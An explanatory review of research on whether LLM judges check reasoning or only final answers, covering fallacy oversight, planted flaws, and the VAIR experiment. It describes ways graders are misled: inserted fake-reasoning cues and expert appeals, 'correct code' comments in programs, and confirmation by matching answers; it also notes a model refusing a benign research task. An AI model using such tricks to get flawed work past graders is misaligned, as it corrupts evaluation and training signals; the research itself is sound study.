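# Do LLM judges grade the reasoning or only the conclusion?

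## How language models grade answers, and what they can miss

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies to requests. An LLM judge, or grader, is an LLM that receives a question and one or more answers, usually written by other language models, and returns a score or picks the better answer. Researchers began using LLM judges because human marking is slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures mostly count the words an answer shares with a reference text, which works poorly for open-ended writing. Many answers contain an argument as well as a conclusion, and a correct conclusion may rest on a circular argument, a missing step or a false cause. Most of the evidence on how reliably LLM judges detect such flaws comes from mathematics, where it is easiest to say what a sound argument is.

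### Uses and forms of judging

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for testing LLM judges, lists three uses for them: ranking models, supplying the reward signal when developers train a model, and picking the best of several candidate answers before a user sees one. A judge's mistake can therefore affect a published score, what a model learns, or the answer a user receives.

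Language models are also used to mark exams and homework, but an early trial in law went badly. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) had several language models sit the qualifying exam for the Polish National Board of Appeal, then compared an automatic examiner's marks with those of a human committee. The automatic examiner gave too much credit for length and legal style, and it sometimes gave fatally flawed answers marks close to a pass. The models' answers averaged 72% for factual correctness but under 40% for legal reasoning, so an examiner that judged only facts and style would have missed most of their faults.

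Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, write the procedure as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where the judge J takes n candidate answers and returns a result R. The judge scores a single answer when n = 1, compares a pair when n = 2, and ranks a list or selects from it when n is larger. The results of these methods often disagree. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLMs-as-Judges* that a judge may give one answer 5 and another 4, then fail to prefer the first when comparing them directly. It may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. The order in which the answers appear also affects the result, so Tan and colleagues show each pair twice, with the positions swapped, and count contradictory judgments as wrong.

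The forms also differ in whether the judge receives a reference solution. A reference gives the judge a fixed standard, though a correct solution may use a different method. Without a reference, the judge relies on its own knowledge of the subject.

Either kind may also work from a rubric, a written set of criteria for awarding or deducting points. The rubric in *RefGrader* (2025), a system for grading competition proofs, lists the milestones of a solution with their point values, and the judge gives credit for reaching the same milestones by an equivalent route. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) uses no reference. Its prompt adopts the 0–7 scale of the International Mathematical Olympiad and has the judge work out the milestones from the problem alone, with weights that add up to seven, before checking the argument. The prompt also tells the judge not to accept a correct final answer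 in place of that check. Prompt writers evidently consider this a real risk, but the judge may still ignore the instruction.

### Right answers and sound arguments

Final-answer correctness and reasoning validity are separate properties of a solution. The first is whether the stated conclusion is right, however the solver reached it. The second is whether each step follows from the question and the earlier steps. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) give each property its own yes-or-no label. The answer label is based on comparing the final answer with a reference answer, and the reasoning label is positive only if every step follows. The task of simplifying 16/64 can illustrate all four combinations of these labels.

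| | Sound reasoning | Flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | Divide top and bottom by 16. The answer is 1/4. | Cancel the 6 in 16 against the 6 in 64. The answer is 1/4. |
| **Wrong answer** | Divide top and bottom by 16 to get 1/4, then miscopy the result. The answer is 1/14. | Divide the top by 2 and the bottom by 4 to get 8/16. The answer is 1/2. |

The example of the cancelled sixes comes from *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which calls this kind of luck a numerical coincidence. Cancelling the sixes in 26/64 gives 2/4, but the correct value is 13/32.

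Suppose a judge never reads the argument, but works out 1/4 itself and checks whether the solution ends in 1/4. It passes the sound solution with the right answer and fails the flawed solution with the wrong one, so its verdicts are correct when the answer and reasoning match. But it also passes the solution that reaches 1/4 by cancelling the sixes, which a judge that reads the steps would fail.

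The miscopied answer does not separate the two judges nearly as well, because both have grounds to mark it down. On a strict reading of Guo and colleagues' definition, no solution can have correct reasoning and a wrong answer, because copying out the result is itself a step, so miscopying it is an error in the reasoning. That leaves the solution with flawed reasoning and a right answer as the one case that shows what a judge's verdict depends on. Failing to penalise a logical error because the conclusion is correct is called fallacy oversight.

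In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested nine reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought (intermediate working) before they answer. As controls, they used solutions whose reasoning and answer were either both right or both wrong. Every model gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the solutions where both were right and marked down at least 97.4% of those where both were wrong. A model could get these results without checking the reasoning, by solving the problem itself and comparing answers.

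The same doubt applies to some well-known tests of judges. *JudgeBench* consists of 350 pairs of answers, sorted into correct and incorrect mostly by their final result. It was hard when it was released, and GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing, but a judge strong enough to solve the problems could score well without following either argument. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) asked experts to make the errors in model-written solutions subtle enough to fool a non-specialist. But it also required each flawed solution to end in a wrong answer, so a judge that knows the right answer can tell the solution is flawed without finding the error.

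### Four faults in an argument

Circular reasoning assumes what it is meant to prove. In one of Sun and colleagues' problems, a collection of 60 toy vehicles has twice as many cars as trucks. Without its academic padding, the circular solution reads: "There are 20 trucks, because 20 is the number that fits the collection."

A missing step is one that an argument needs but does not state. In another of their problems, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The faulty solution reads, "After the first stop 40 miles remain, so the stops are 25 miles apart." It never subtracts the 15 miles that remain after the second stop. This fault is hard to catch because a capable reader supplies the subtraction without noticing. *LogicGraph* (2026) gives an example from formal logic, where a solution draws a conclusion from two facts but leaves out the rule that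 connects them. A program that checks strict logical entailment rejected the step, but the LLM judges passed it.

An unsupported premise is a claim that neither the question nor the earlier steps supply. Mang and colleagues describe a solver who needs the largest possible area of a triangle and writes, "Take the triangle to be equilateral." The answer is right because the largest triangle is equilateral, but the solution never shows that.

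Unlike the other errors, false cause is more an error of explanation than of calculation. It joins two true statements with a wrong "because", as in "Ice floats on water because it is cold." Ice actually floats because it is less dense than water. *CLEAR-3K* (2025) tests language models on such pairs. The larger models were good at rejecting an explanation when one of the statements was false, but less good when both were true and only the link between them was wrong.

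Studies differ on how serious a fault must be before it counts. Mang and colleagues include an example in which a solver divides by x without checking that x is not zero, in a problem where x turns out to be 2. Many teachers would overlook that. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) allows its human annotators to disregard minor errors that don't affect the final answer. Under the prompt in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, a step earns no credit if the solver probably intended it but did not write it down. The same solution could be sound under one standard and flawed under the other, so figures from different studies are comparable only to the extent that their standards agree.

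### False acceptance and false rejection

A judge of reasoning can go wrong in two directions. Its false acceptance rate is the share of flawed solutions that it passes as sound. Its false rejection rate is the share of sound solutions that it marks as flawed. (The more familiar term "false positive" is best avoided here. Mang and colleagues use it for a solution with a right answer and bad reasoning, while for Guo and colleagues it is a sound solution that a judge wrongly flags.)

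Neither rate means much alone. A judge that rejects every solution has a false acceptance rate of zero but is useless, and it can still get a high combined score. Guo and colleagues report an F1 score, which averages precision (the share of flagged solutions that really are flawed) with recall (the share of flawed solutions that the judge flags). Their human experts found sound reasoning in only 39.7% of the solutions to 146 problems that ask for an answer. On those problems, a judge that rejected every solution would have a recall of 100%, a precision of about 60% and an F1 of about 75%. Gemini 2.0 Flash, acting as a plain judge on their full collection, which includes proofs, scored 75.9%. The two sets of problems are not identical, but a score so close to 75% shows very little skill.

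In Sun and colleagues' data, the nine models wrongly marked down between 3.4% and 9.5% of the sound solutions. Claude Fable 5 gave full marks to 16.6% of the flawed solutions with right answers, and OpenAI's o1 gave full marks to 74.8%. So the weaker graders erred mostly by being too lenient. The scoring slightly overstates how well the models catch flaws, because any score below 3 on the 0-to-3 scale counts as catching the flaw, even if the model took the mark off for some other reason.

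The share of flawed solutions also affects how often a judge's rejections are correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 solutions are flawed, and a judge accepts 20% of the flawed solutions and rejects 10% of the sound ones. It rejects 80 flawed solutions and 90 sound ones, so more than half of its rejections are mistakes. If half the solutions were flawed, nearly nine in ten of the same judge's rejections would be correct.

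### Where the test material comes from

To measure false acceptance, researchers need solutions that they know reach the correct conclusion with bad reasoning. One way to get them is to damage sound solutions. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) used a single instruction telling a language model to make the reasoning as convoluted and incorrect as possible without changing the conclusion. Sun and colleagues made more specific changes. They deleted a necessary step, shuffled the steps, or removed a premise from the question so that the original solution relied on an unstated assumption. For circular arguments, they had a model write new solutions. They then checked all 1,001 altered items by hand.

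The main advantage of planting a flaw is that the experimenter knows what is wrong and can compare the damaged solution with the sound original. But planted flaws can be artificial. Few solvers write their steps in random order, and a model told to write a chaotic solution may produce something far easier to spot than an honest mistake. Deleting steps may not create a flaw at all, since a reasonable marker might accept what remains as terse but adequate. Checking the altered solutions by hand helps with this, but the people who planted the flaw still decide whether the solution is really flawed.

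Expert annotators instead label mistakes that models make on their own. In *Brains vs. Bytes*, Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025) recruited seven evaluators, who all were former national olympiad medallists or had finished or were pursuing a relevant doctorate. The evaluators labelled the fallacies in model solutions to problems from the Olympiad's shortlists, and a team lead checked the labels for consistency. Guo and colleagues used mathematics graduate students as annotators, and three different experts reviewed each label in turn.

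This material is the most realistic available, but it is also the slowest to make. Guo and colleagues' collection has only 204 problems, and Mang and colleagues dropped four problems because the solutions were beyond their annotators' expertise or too uncertain to judge. Natural flaws also don't come with a corrected version of the same solution, so it is harder to tell whether a judge missed the flaw or found the problem difficult. The solutions in these collections come from models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o1, and newer models may make different mistakes.

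In the cheapest method, a model writes a false explanation for a true answer and then checks its own text. Nobody has to label anything, so the method works in subjects where expert markers are scarce. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, gave ten models this task on questions from general reasoning, medicine and finance. Their prompt includes the example that 2 + 2 is 4 because adding two and two gives five once you carry the extra unit. Each model then answers yes or no to whether its text pairs a correct answer with incorrect reasoning. In a companion test, the model writes a correct answer with a correct explanation and checks that in the same way.

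The results are hard to interpret because the same model writes and judges the explanations, so the judge has the same blind spots as the writer. If it answers "no", it may have missed the error or failed to write one, and without an outside label we can't tell which. Some models also refuse to write a deliberately wrong explanation, as GPT-5.2 did for a question about exercise at the age of 56. Refusals removed 7.6% of the cases at that stage, and those cases may not be a random sample. Mancoridis and Hitzig list a tendency to say yes as an unsolved problem. It is serious here because "yes" is the right answer in both tests, so a model that always said yes would get a perfect score on each.

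## Early tests with scrambled logic and imitation reasoning

*Justice or Prejudice?*, which appeared in October 2024, includes an early attempt to measure fallacy oversight. This is one of twelve biases of LLM judges that the paper lists, along with others such as a preference for longer answers or for answers with invented citations. The paper also introduces a procedure called CALM for measuring these biases. In most of its tests, a judge compares two answers, the researchers alter one answer or the instructions, and the judge compares the pair again. The models in the study are now old, but later work still uses its questions and method.

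### The CALM test

The catalogue illustrates fallacy oversight with two short arguments that 3.8 is greater than 3.11. One reads, "0.8 is greater than 0.11, so 3.8 > 3.11." The other says 3.8 is greater because it has fewer digits. Both reach the right conclusion, but the second relies on a false rule, since 3.1 has fewer digits than 3.25 and is smaller.

The actual test used much cruder errors. The researchers took 500 questions with known answers: 150 school word problems from GSM8K, 150 competition problems from MATH, and 200 science questions from ScienceQA. GPT-4-Turbo wrote two correct and complete answers to each question, one clear and the other deliberately muddled, and a judge compared them. GPT-4-Turbo then rewrote the clear answer under instructions to make its reasoning "completely chaotic and incorrect", and the judge compared the rewritten answer with the muddled one. The judge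 should now prefer the muddled answer, because unclear writing is a smaller fault than incorrect reasoning.

The rewrite keeps the final answer, so a judge that looked only at conclusions would have no reason to prefer either answer, before or after.

The six judges scored between 91.7% and 98.5%. The table also shows how often each judge repeated its verdict when given an unaltered pair again, and how often it kept its verdict after GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the better answer in an angry tone.

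| Judge | Fallacy oversight score | Same verdict, unaltered pair | Same verdict, better answer made angry |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 91.7% | 99.8% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 96.9% | 99.0% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 98.4% | 99.8% | 24.3% |
| GLM-4 | 97.9% | 97.0% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98.5% | 99.9% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2-72B | 93.5% | 99.4% | 28.3% |

### Two opposite readings of one score

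The researchers define the fallacy oversight score in two incompatible ways. The main text defines it as a "robustness rate", the share of verdicts that stay the same after the alteration. By that definition, GPT-4o's score of 98.4% means it almost always stuck with the answer whose reasoning had been damaged, and all six judges missed nearly all the bad reasoning. The appendix counts a changed verdict as correct for this particular bias, so the same score would mean that GPT-4o almost always abandoned the damaged answer.

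The appendix is almost certainly correct. Five of the six judges dropped the better answer in more than 60% of pairs only because it sounded angry, so it is hard to believe they would keep preferring an answer whose logic was nonsense.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reran CALM's questions and found a similar result. It tested seven LLM judges and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The paper treats a changed verdict as the correct reaction to broken reasoning. The typical decision model lowered its probability for the answer with broken reasoning by 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly a complete reversal.

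*Justice or Prejudice?* also reports a test of fallacy oversight in which models named biases instead of grading answers. They read a judging prompt along with definitions of eight biases, and had to name the bias that the prompt contained. The results look much worse, with GPT-4-Turbo recognising fallacy oversight in only 52% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 46%. But GPT-4-Turbo replied that there was no bias in only 4% of these cases, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did, so they nearly always saw something wrong and often misnamed it. This is a weakness at classifying biases, and we can infer little from it about whether either model would mark down a bad argument.

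### Why wrecked logic is easy to catch

Even on the favourable reading, the judges' high scores on answers full of errors don't show that they reliably detect individual errors. Suppose a judge has a 30% chance of detecting any given error. It will miss 70% of the solutions that contain a single error. If a solution contains ten errors, and the chances of detecting each are independent, the judge will miss all ten with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. It would therefore score about 97% on such solutions, which is close to GPT-4-Turbo's score.

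The judge may not need to find an error, because convoluted text is bad writing whatever its logic. The rewriting prompt also tells GPT-4-Turbo to keep the original style, which is hard to reconcile with its other instructions. The judges are told to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and a judge could reject a rambling answer on several of these grounds without following the argument. The judge was also given a more sensible answer to the same question, so it only had to decide which of the two was worse.

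A judge can fill in a small gap, like the missing rule in *LogicGraph*, but it can't repair a chaotic answer. This difference seems to matter, since o1 accepted most of the solutions that Sun and colleagues damaged more selectively.

One of CALM's examples illustrates the point, apparently by accident. The question is whether the word "laughter" would appear on a dictionary page with the guide words "lever" and "litter". The supposedly better answer is no, because "laughter" comes after "litter" in the alphabet. The conclusion is right but the reason is false, because "laughter" comes before "lever". Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the judge with the highest score on wrecked reasoning, missed the error, described both answers as accurate and praised this one for its clear explanation. CALM prints the exchange to show the effect of an angry tone and does not comment on the error. A single case can't establish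 a rate, but this one is very close to the 3.8 example.

### Stronger authors and predictable verdicts

If judges respond to how an answer reads, their verdicts should depend on which model wrote it. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in mathematics. Eight models, from Gemma 2 2B to Qwen 2.5 72B, solved problems from GSM8K, MATH and the multiple-choice set AQUA-RAT. The same models then judged pairs of solutions, deciding whether both were correct, neither was, only the first was, or only the second was. Each judge saw every pair in both orders.

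The judges did best on easy problems. Llama 3.1 70B classified 90% of the GSM8K pairs correctly, but only 74% of the AQUA-RAT pairs and 61% of the MATH pairs. The best judges recognised more than 95% of the pairs in which both solutions were right, and did worst when both were wrong.

On pairs with one right answer and one wrong one, the judge Llama 3.1 70B sometimes came close to 100% accuracy when a much stronger model gave the right answer. When the weaker model gave it, the judges' accuracy was often below 20%. The gap in ability between the two answering models accounted for more than 78% of the variation in a judge's accuracy on these pairs.

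Stephan and colleagues suspect that stronger models mislead the judges by writing more convincingly. At least two other explanations fit the same figures. A judge may solve the problem itself and make the same mistake as the stronger model, or the weaker model may have reached the right answer by luck. The study counts a solution as correct if its final answer is correct, so a judge that rejected a lucky guess because of its bad reasoning would be marked wrong. Some of the apparent bias could therefore be good judging, particularly on multiple-choice questions, where guessing is easy.

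To examine style more directly, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict each judge's verdicts from the text of the two solutions. Some classifiers used word frequencies, and others used only short sequences of word classes, such as a noun followed by a verb. The classifiers predicted 69% to 76% of the verdicts correctly.

Stephan and colleagues show that the judges' verdicts are partly predictable from surface features of the solutions, but not that those features cause the verdicts. Their inference that the judges decide largely independently of the reasoning therefore does not follow. A solution's wording also reveals what kind of problem it answers. If the problem is easy, both solutions are probably right, and a competent judge will probably answer "both correct". A classifier could use this to predict verdicts even if the judge had checked every step.

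The judges were much better at ranking models than at picking individual answers. Across a whole set of problems, every large judge reliably chose more answers from the better model. But when the researchers kept whichever answer the judge picked, accuracy was on average only 0.9 percentage points higher than the better model's with Qwen 2.5 14B as the judge, and 0.3 points higher with Llama 3.1 70B. Having the judge solve the problem too and taking a majority vote of the three answers worked at least as well on average. A preference for strong models would produce both results, because it ranks the models correctly but leads the judge to the wrong answer when only the weaker model is right. These results come from a single judging prompt, so different wording might change the figures.

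### Text that imitates reasoning

Stephan and colleagues worked with each model's existing style. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, instead inserted text that resembles reasoning. They tested 17 models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI families, including GPT-5, on eight sets of 100 questions. Four sets contain exam questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology, each reduced to the right option and one wrong one. The other four contain pairs of chatbot replies, with one reply in each pair labelled as preferred.

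The researchers placed some short insertions ("wait wait", "Let me think." or "However, on the second thought.") between the two options, and always put the wrong option second. Other insertions came after both options and supported the wrong one. These were a sentence about what most experts believe, a flawed argument in several steps, or a passage of feigned second thoughts.

The short cues lowered accuracy moderately. On Truthy-DPO, a collection of chatbot replies chosen to test truthfulness, the average accuracy of ordinary models fell from 65% to about 56%, and that of reasoning models fell from 63% to 57%. On the history and psychology questions, the losses were only one to three percentage points. Averaged over the three short cues, ordinary models lost more accuracy than reasoning models on seven of the eight collections, though often by a small margin. These results don't support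 the abstract's claim that reasoning models had sharper drops on the chatbot replies.

Reasoning models did change their verdicts more often. But Wang and colleagues ran every model at a setting that adds randomness, and did not subtract the verdicts that would change if the model simply saw the same question twice. In a preliminary test on 100 history questions, "let me think" lowered o1-mini's accuracy from 77% to 67%, while 38% of its verdicts changed. For both figures to hold, 24 verdicts must have moved to the wrong option and 14 to the right one. A cue that favours the wrong option cannot explain those 14. (The figures for o1 in the same test are not even possible as they stand. Its accuracy fell by six points, but only 4% of its verdicts changed.)

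*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) switched reasoning on and off in small Qwen 3 models and applied several manipulations from CALM. This is a better-controlled way to find out whether reasoning makes a judge easier to mislead than comparing different model families. With reasoning on, the 4-billion-parameter model gave consistent verdicts in 91% of cases when the answers swapped places, up from 83%. When the researchers padded the worse answer, consistency rose from 74% to 83%. They did not test fallacy oversight, and they used only small models.

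The longer insertions in the study by Wang and colleagues had much larger effects. On plain chemistry questions, ordinary models averaged 78% accuracy and reasoning models 76%. Adding the sentence about experts lowered the averages to 42% and 55%, and the other two insertions had similar effects. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-5 scored between 58% and 64% on these altered questions. The comparison with the plain questions is approximate because the plain version always put the wrong option second, while the altered version mixed the order, but the ordinary models' 36-point drop is far too large to dismiss for that reason.

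It is less clear that the models were responding to the look of reasoning. The sentence about experts contains no reasoning, only an appeal to other people's opinions, yet it did the most harm on Truthy-DPO. It left ordinary models at 49% and reasoning models at 44%, while both averaged 60% with the multi-step argument. One printed chain of thought shows how such an appeal can work. Comparing two replies to a question about nearby restaurants, DeepSeek-R1 repeated the claim that experts favour one of them, then supplied a reason why they would.

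The inserted text also didn't belong to either answer. A judge could take it as a comment from the user or as information about the correct result. The experiment therefore measures how easily a judge accepts an outside suggestion, not whether it checks the argument inside a solution.

Wang and colleagues tried two remedies. One was a system prompt that warned against hasty conclusions and elaborate but empty reasoning, and the other told the model to reflect on whether superficial features were influencing it. These prompts raised the average accuracy of reasoning models by 4 to 10 points on chemistry questions with short cues. Some of that gain may come from the prompts improving chemistry answers in general, since the comparison does not include the same prompts on unaltered questions. The remedies were unreliable on Truthy-DPO, where, for example, the warning lowered the average accuracy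 of ordinary models by 12 points after the feigned second thoughts.

The abstract also reports that reflection lowered the accuracy of reasoning models by 8% on subjective questions. Almost all of that drop comes from o1-mini, which fell from 99% to 20% on Truthy-DPO with one of the short cues. The other nine reasoning models averaged about 65% with and without the reflection prompt, so the result gives no reason to think that reflection generally makes reasoning models worse judges.

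### Surface form as a third influence

These judges respond to more than the conclusion. In CALM's pairs, both conclusions are right, yet a change of tone often reversed the verdict. When GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the better answer in an angry tone, under instructions to leave the content and conclusion alone, GPT-4o reversed its choice in about three-quarters of cases.

Tone is an imperfect test because the judge's instructions mention helpfulness, and a polite answer can reasonably be considered more helpful than a rude one. The rewrites may also have changed more than the tone. Lukassen and colleagues found that some emotional rewrites changed the verdicts of almost every LLM judge and others almost none, which could mean that the rewrites that changed verdicts also made the answer less clear.

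Computer code provides cleaner evidence, because renaming a program's variables does not change what the program does. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) collected 200 programming problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect human-written program for every problem. Judges had to decide whether each program worked. GPT-4o rejected 63.3% of the original incorrect Java programs, but only 55.8% after the researchers replaced the variable names with random 24-letter strings. The same change lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's rejection rate for incorrect Python programs from 63.5% to 51.8%.

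Comments in the code had even larger effects. When the researchers added the words "correct code" to incorrect Java programs, GPT-4o rejected only 51.0% of them. A comment that misdescribed the program's task lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate for correct Java programs from 86.5% to 59.8%. Moon and colleagues then had judges write test cases before giving a verdict, but the biases remained. Surface form changed whether the judge considered a program correct, not just which of two good answers it preferred.

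Newer judges are less affected by some of these influences. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), the average bias score across twelve kinds of bias is 35.2 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 10.2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), harmless padding had much less effect on the stronger judges. The bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for MiniMax models.

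When Lukassen and colleagues reran CALM, swapping the order of two answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts from each of the five 2026 LLM judges, beyond those that changed when the test was simply repeated. The figures for the two 2024 judges were 37 and 21. But the newer judges were no less sensitive to emotional tone or invented citations. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, whereas all five newer judges penalised it, even when it was added to the better answer. On the questions with known answers, padding and changes of tone together lowered the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 97% to 84%, and that of GPT-6.1 Sol from 94% to 77%.

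Surface form matters most when a judge is unsure. This is visible in the typed decision models, which report probabilities. Across most of the tests, an alteration flipped 30% of the verdicts that a decision model gave with a probability below 0.6, compared with 3% of those it gave with a probability above 0.9. Citations on the better answer and tone were exceptions, reversing even confident verdicts.

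Surface form therefore influences a judge's verdict, as do the conclusion and the argument. This makes CALM's high scores harder to interpret, because its rewrites damaged both the prose and the logic, and a judge could have reacted to either. To test whether a judge follows the argument, researchers have to add a flaw without making the writing worse.

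## Planted flaws behind correct answers: the VAIR experiment

Sun and colleagues planted flaws of this kind in solutions to school and competition mathematics problems. Every solution in their collection, VAIR ("Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning"), reaches the expected answer through flawed reasoning. Three of the four kinds of flaw leave the original sentences unchanged, so graders have little bad writing to object to. The experiment also tests much newer models than CALM did, including GPT 6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, and gives people the same grading task.

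### The flawed solutions and the controls

Each item began as a problem with a sound reference solution. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH, and the GSM8K and MATH portions of ProcessBench, a newer test of whether models can find errors in solutions. Sun and colleagues included ProcessBench in case the models had memorised older answers. Of the 1,001 items, 479 are based on GSM8K problems and 522 on the harder MATH problems.

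| Flaw | What the researchers changed | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premises | Removed a fact from the question and left the solution alone | 258 |
| Missing reasoning | Deleted an essential step from the solution | 228 |
| Shuffled reasoning | Put the steps of the solution in random order | 259 |
| Circular reasoning | Had Gemini 3 Flash write a new solution that merely asserts the answer | 256 |

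The items with missing premises don't quite fit the collection's name. If the question about toy vehicles no longer gave the total of 60, a solution that used 60 would be relying on a number it wasn't given. But 20 would no longer be the right answer either, because the question would have no right answer. Sun and colleagues call such an answer valid because it follows from the solution's own steps. A grader could still catch the fault by trying to solve the question and finding that it can't be solved.

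The circular solutions also look nothing like ordinary homework, because Gemini 3 Flash was prompted to sound authoritative and to hide the lack of logic with fancy words.

The two control sets have 861 solutions each. The sound set consists of the reference solutions. For the other, Gemini 3 Flash wrote solutions with a plausible mistake and a wrong answer, and the researchers reviewed them by hand.

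### The grading task

The models solved the original problems and, as a separate task, graded solutions. The grading prompt casts the model as an expert mathematics teacher. It asks for a grade based strictly on the validity of the reasoning, and tells the model to look for errors and logical gaps before choosing one. The rubric runs from 0 to 3:

- **3:** every part of the answer is accurate and complete.
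- **2:** the answer is mostly right but has minor errors.
- **1:** the answer is only partly correct, or has significant errors such as logical leaps.
- **0:** nothing is correct, or the student invented a premise.

Six graded examples follow, all about a class of 24 students in which half are reading, a third are playing board games and the rest are catching up on homework. A sound solution gets 3, the same solution with an error in the last subtraction gets 2, and the same solution with its steps in the wrong order gets 1. In two examples, the question omits the facts. A student who uses the missing numbers anyway gets 0, and one who replies that the question is unsolvable gets 3. The last example, a completely wrong calculation, gets 0. None of the six has a missing step or a circular argument.

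Any grade below 3 counts as catching a flaw, so a model could get credit for deducting a mark over untidy writing. Such a model would presumably give a 2, but most of the models rarely did. When they marked down a flawed solution, they usually gave it 0 or 1. The exception is Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gave a 2 to 19.9% of the flawed solutions, so its catch rate would fall by about 20 percentage points if only grades of 0 and 1 counted.

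### Full marks for a circular answer

The problem about the 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, shows how a strong model can go wrong. If there are t trucks, then t + 2t = 60, so t = 20.

The circular solution never does this calculation. It cites a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and a "Law of Categorical Consistency", states that the number of trucks must be 20, and adds that with any other number this would not be the collection in the question. GPT 6 Astra gave it 3 out of 3. In its explanation, it credited the student with seeing that the number of trucks plus twice that number is 60, and supplied the equation 3t = 60, which appears nowhere in the solution. It also wrote that the invented principles justified nothing, but treated them as a fault of style and deducted no marks.

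One sentence in the solution does hint at an argument. It describes 20 as the value that completes the set of 60 when doubled to represent cars, which a generous reader could take as a check that 20 trucks and 40 cars make 60 vehicles. Guessing 20 and confirming that it meets both conditions is a legitimate way to solve the problem, since only one number can meet them. But the student never writes down the 40 or adds it to the 20, and most of the text only insists that 20 is correct. The solution doesn't deserve full marks, but GPT 6 Astra expanded a hint that was already there, which is a less serious fault than inventing an argument.

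The case is also unrepresentative, because circular reasoning was the flaw that the models caught most reliably.

### Strong solvers, uneven graders

All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, and they also did well on the controls. They were much less accurate on the flawed solutions with the expected answer:

| Model | Flawed solutions marked down |
|---|---|
| o1 | 25.2% |
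| GPT 5 | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% |

GPT 5.4, GPT 6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored between DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models generally did better, and Sun and colleagues suggest that some developers may already have found ways to train models to evaluate reasoning.

The VAIR paper defines the production-evaluation gap as a model's accuracy at solving the problems minus its accuracy at grading the flawed solutions. The gap reaches 73 percentage points for the worst model. The paper attributes much of it to answer confirmation bias, the tendency to accept reasoning because the final answer matches the one the grader expects.

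That explanation relies partly on the contrast with the wrong-answer control, where the models caught nearly everything. Gemini 3 Flash wrote all the solutions in that control, so a grader might have recognised Gemini's style instead of the mistakes. To check, the researchers had Gemini write 240 new wrong solutions that copied the tone, notation and layout of the reference solutions. In one, a customer owes £18,000 and pays £3,000. The solution says £12,000 remains and then correctly divides that into six instalments.

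Five models graded the 240 new solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked down 239, GPT-5 234, Claude Sonnet 4.6 229, GPT-5.4 225 and Claude Opus 4.7 213. Opus therefore missed 11.3%, compared with 2.6% of the original wrong-answer set. Style had apparently made the original set easier for Opus to grade, but the effect is much too small to explain its lower score on VAIR.

Even with the style matched, the two sets of solutions differ in a larger way, which is the kind of mistake they contain. The wrong-answer solutions contain false statements, such as 18,000 − 3,000 = 12,000, while a solution with a missing step or shuffled steps may contain none. Because the sets also differ in the final answer, comparing their scores can't show which difference misled the graders. Sun and colleagues separate the two in further experiments, where changing only the final answer reversed many verdicts.

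### Results by flaw

The models caught most of the circular solutions, but many struggled with shuffled steps and all did poorly with missing steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 outperformed the others most on missing premises and shuffled steps. Flaws were harder to catch in MATH problems than in GSM8K problems.

A lenient reading of the rubric might explain some of this, so a stricter prompt is a useful comparison. Sun and colleagues tried one on four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The prompt is much shorter, and the model only has to judge whether the solution is correct or incorrect. Its "crucial rule" is that the model must fail any solution with logical gaps or leaps, invalid steps or invented premises, even if the final answer is right. All four models were still much worse at grading solutions than at solving the problems. A breakdown for three of them,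 which seems to use these yes-or-no verdicts, shows roughly the same order of difficulty as the closed models.

| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7% | 88.3% | 100.0% |
| Missing premises | 68.2% | 63.0% | 73.2% |
| Missing reasoning | 41.1% | 13.7% | 37.5% |
| Shuffled reasoning | 22.8% | 17.2% | 50.0% |

These percentages probably come from a held-out portion of the collection, so small differences between them mean little. The differences between flaws are much too large for that to matter. (Process reward models, which score each step of a solution separately, had the same trouble with missing steps.)

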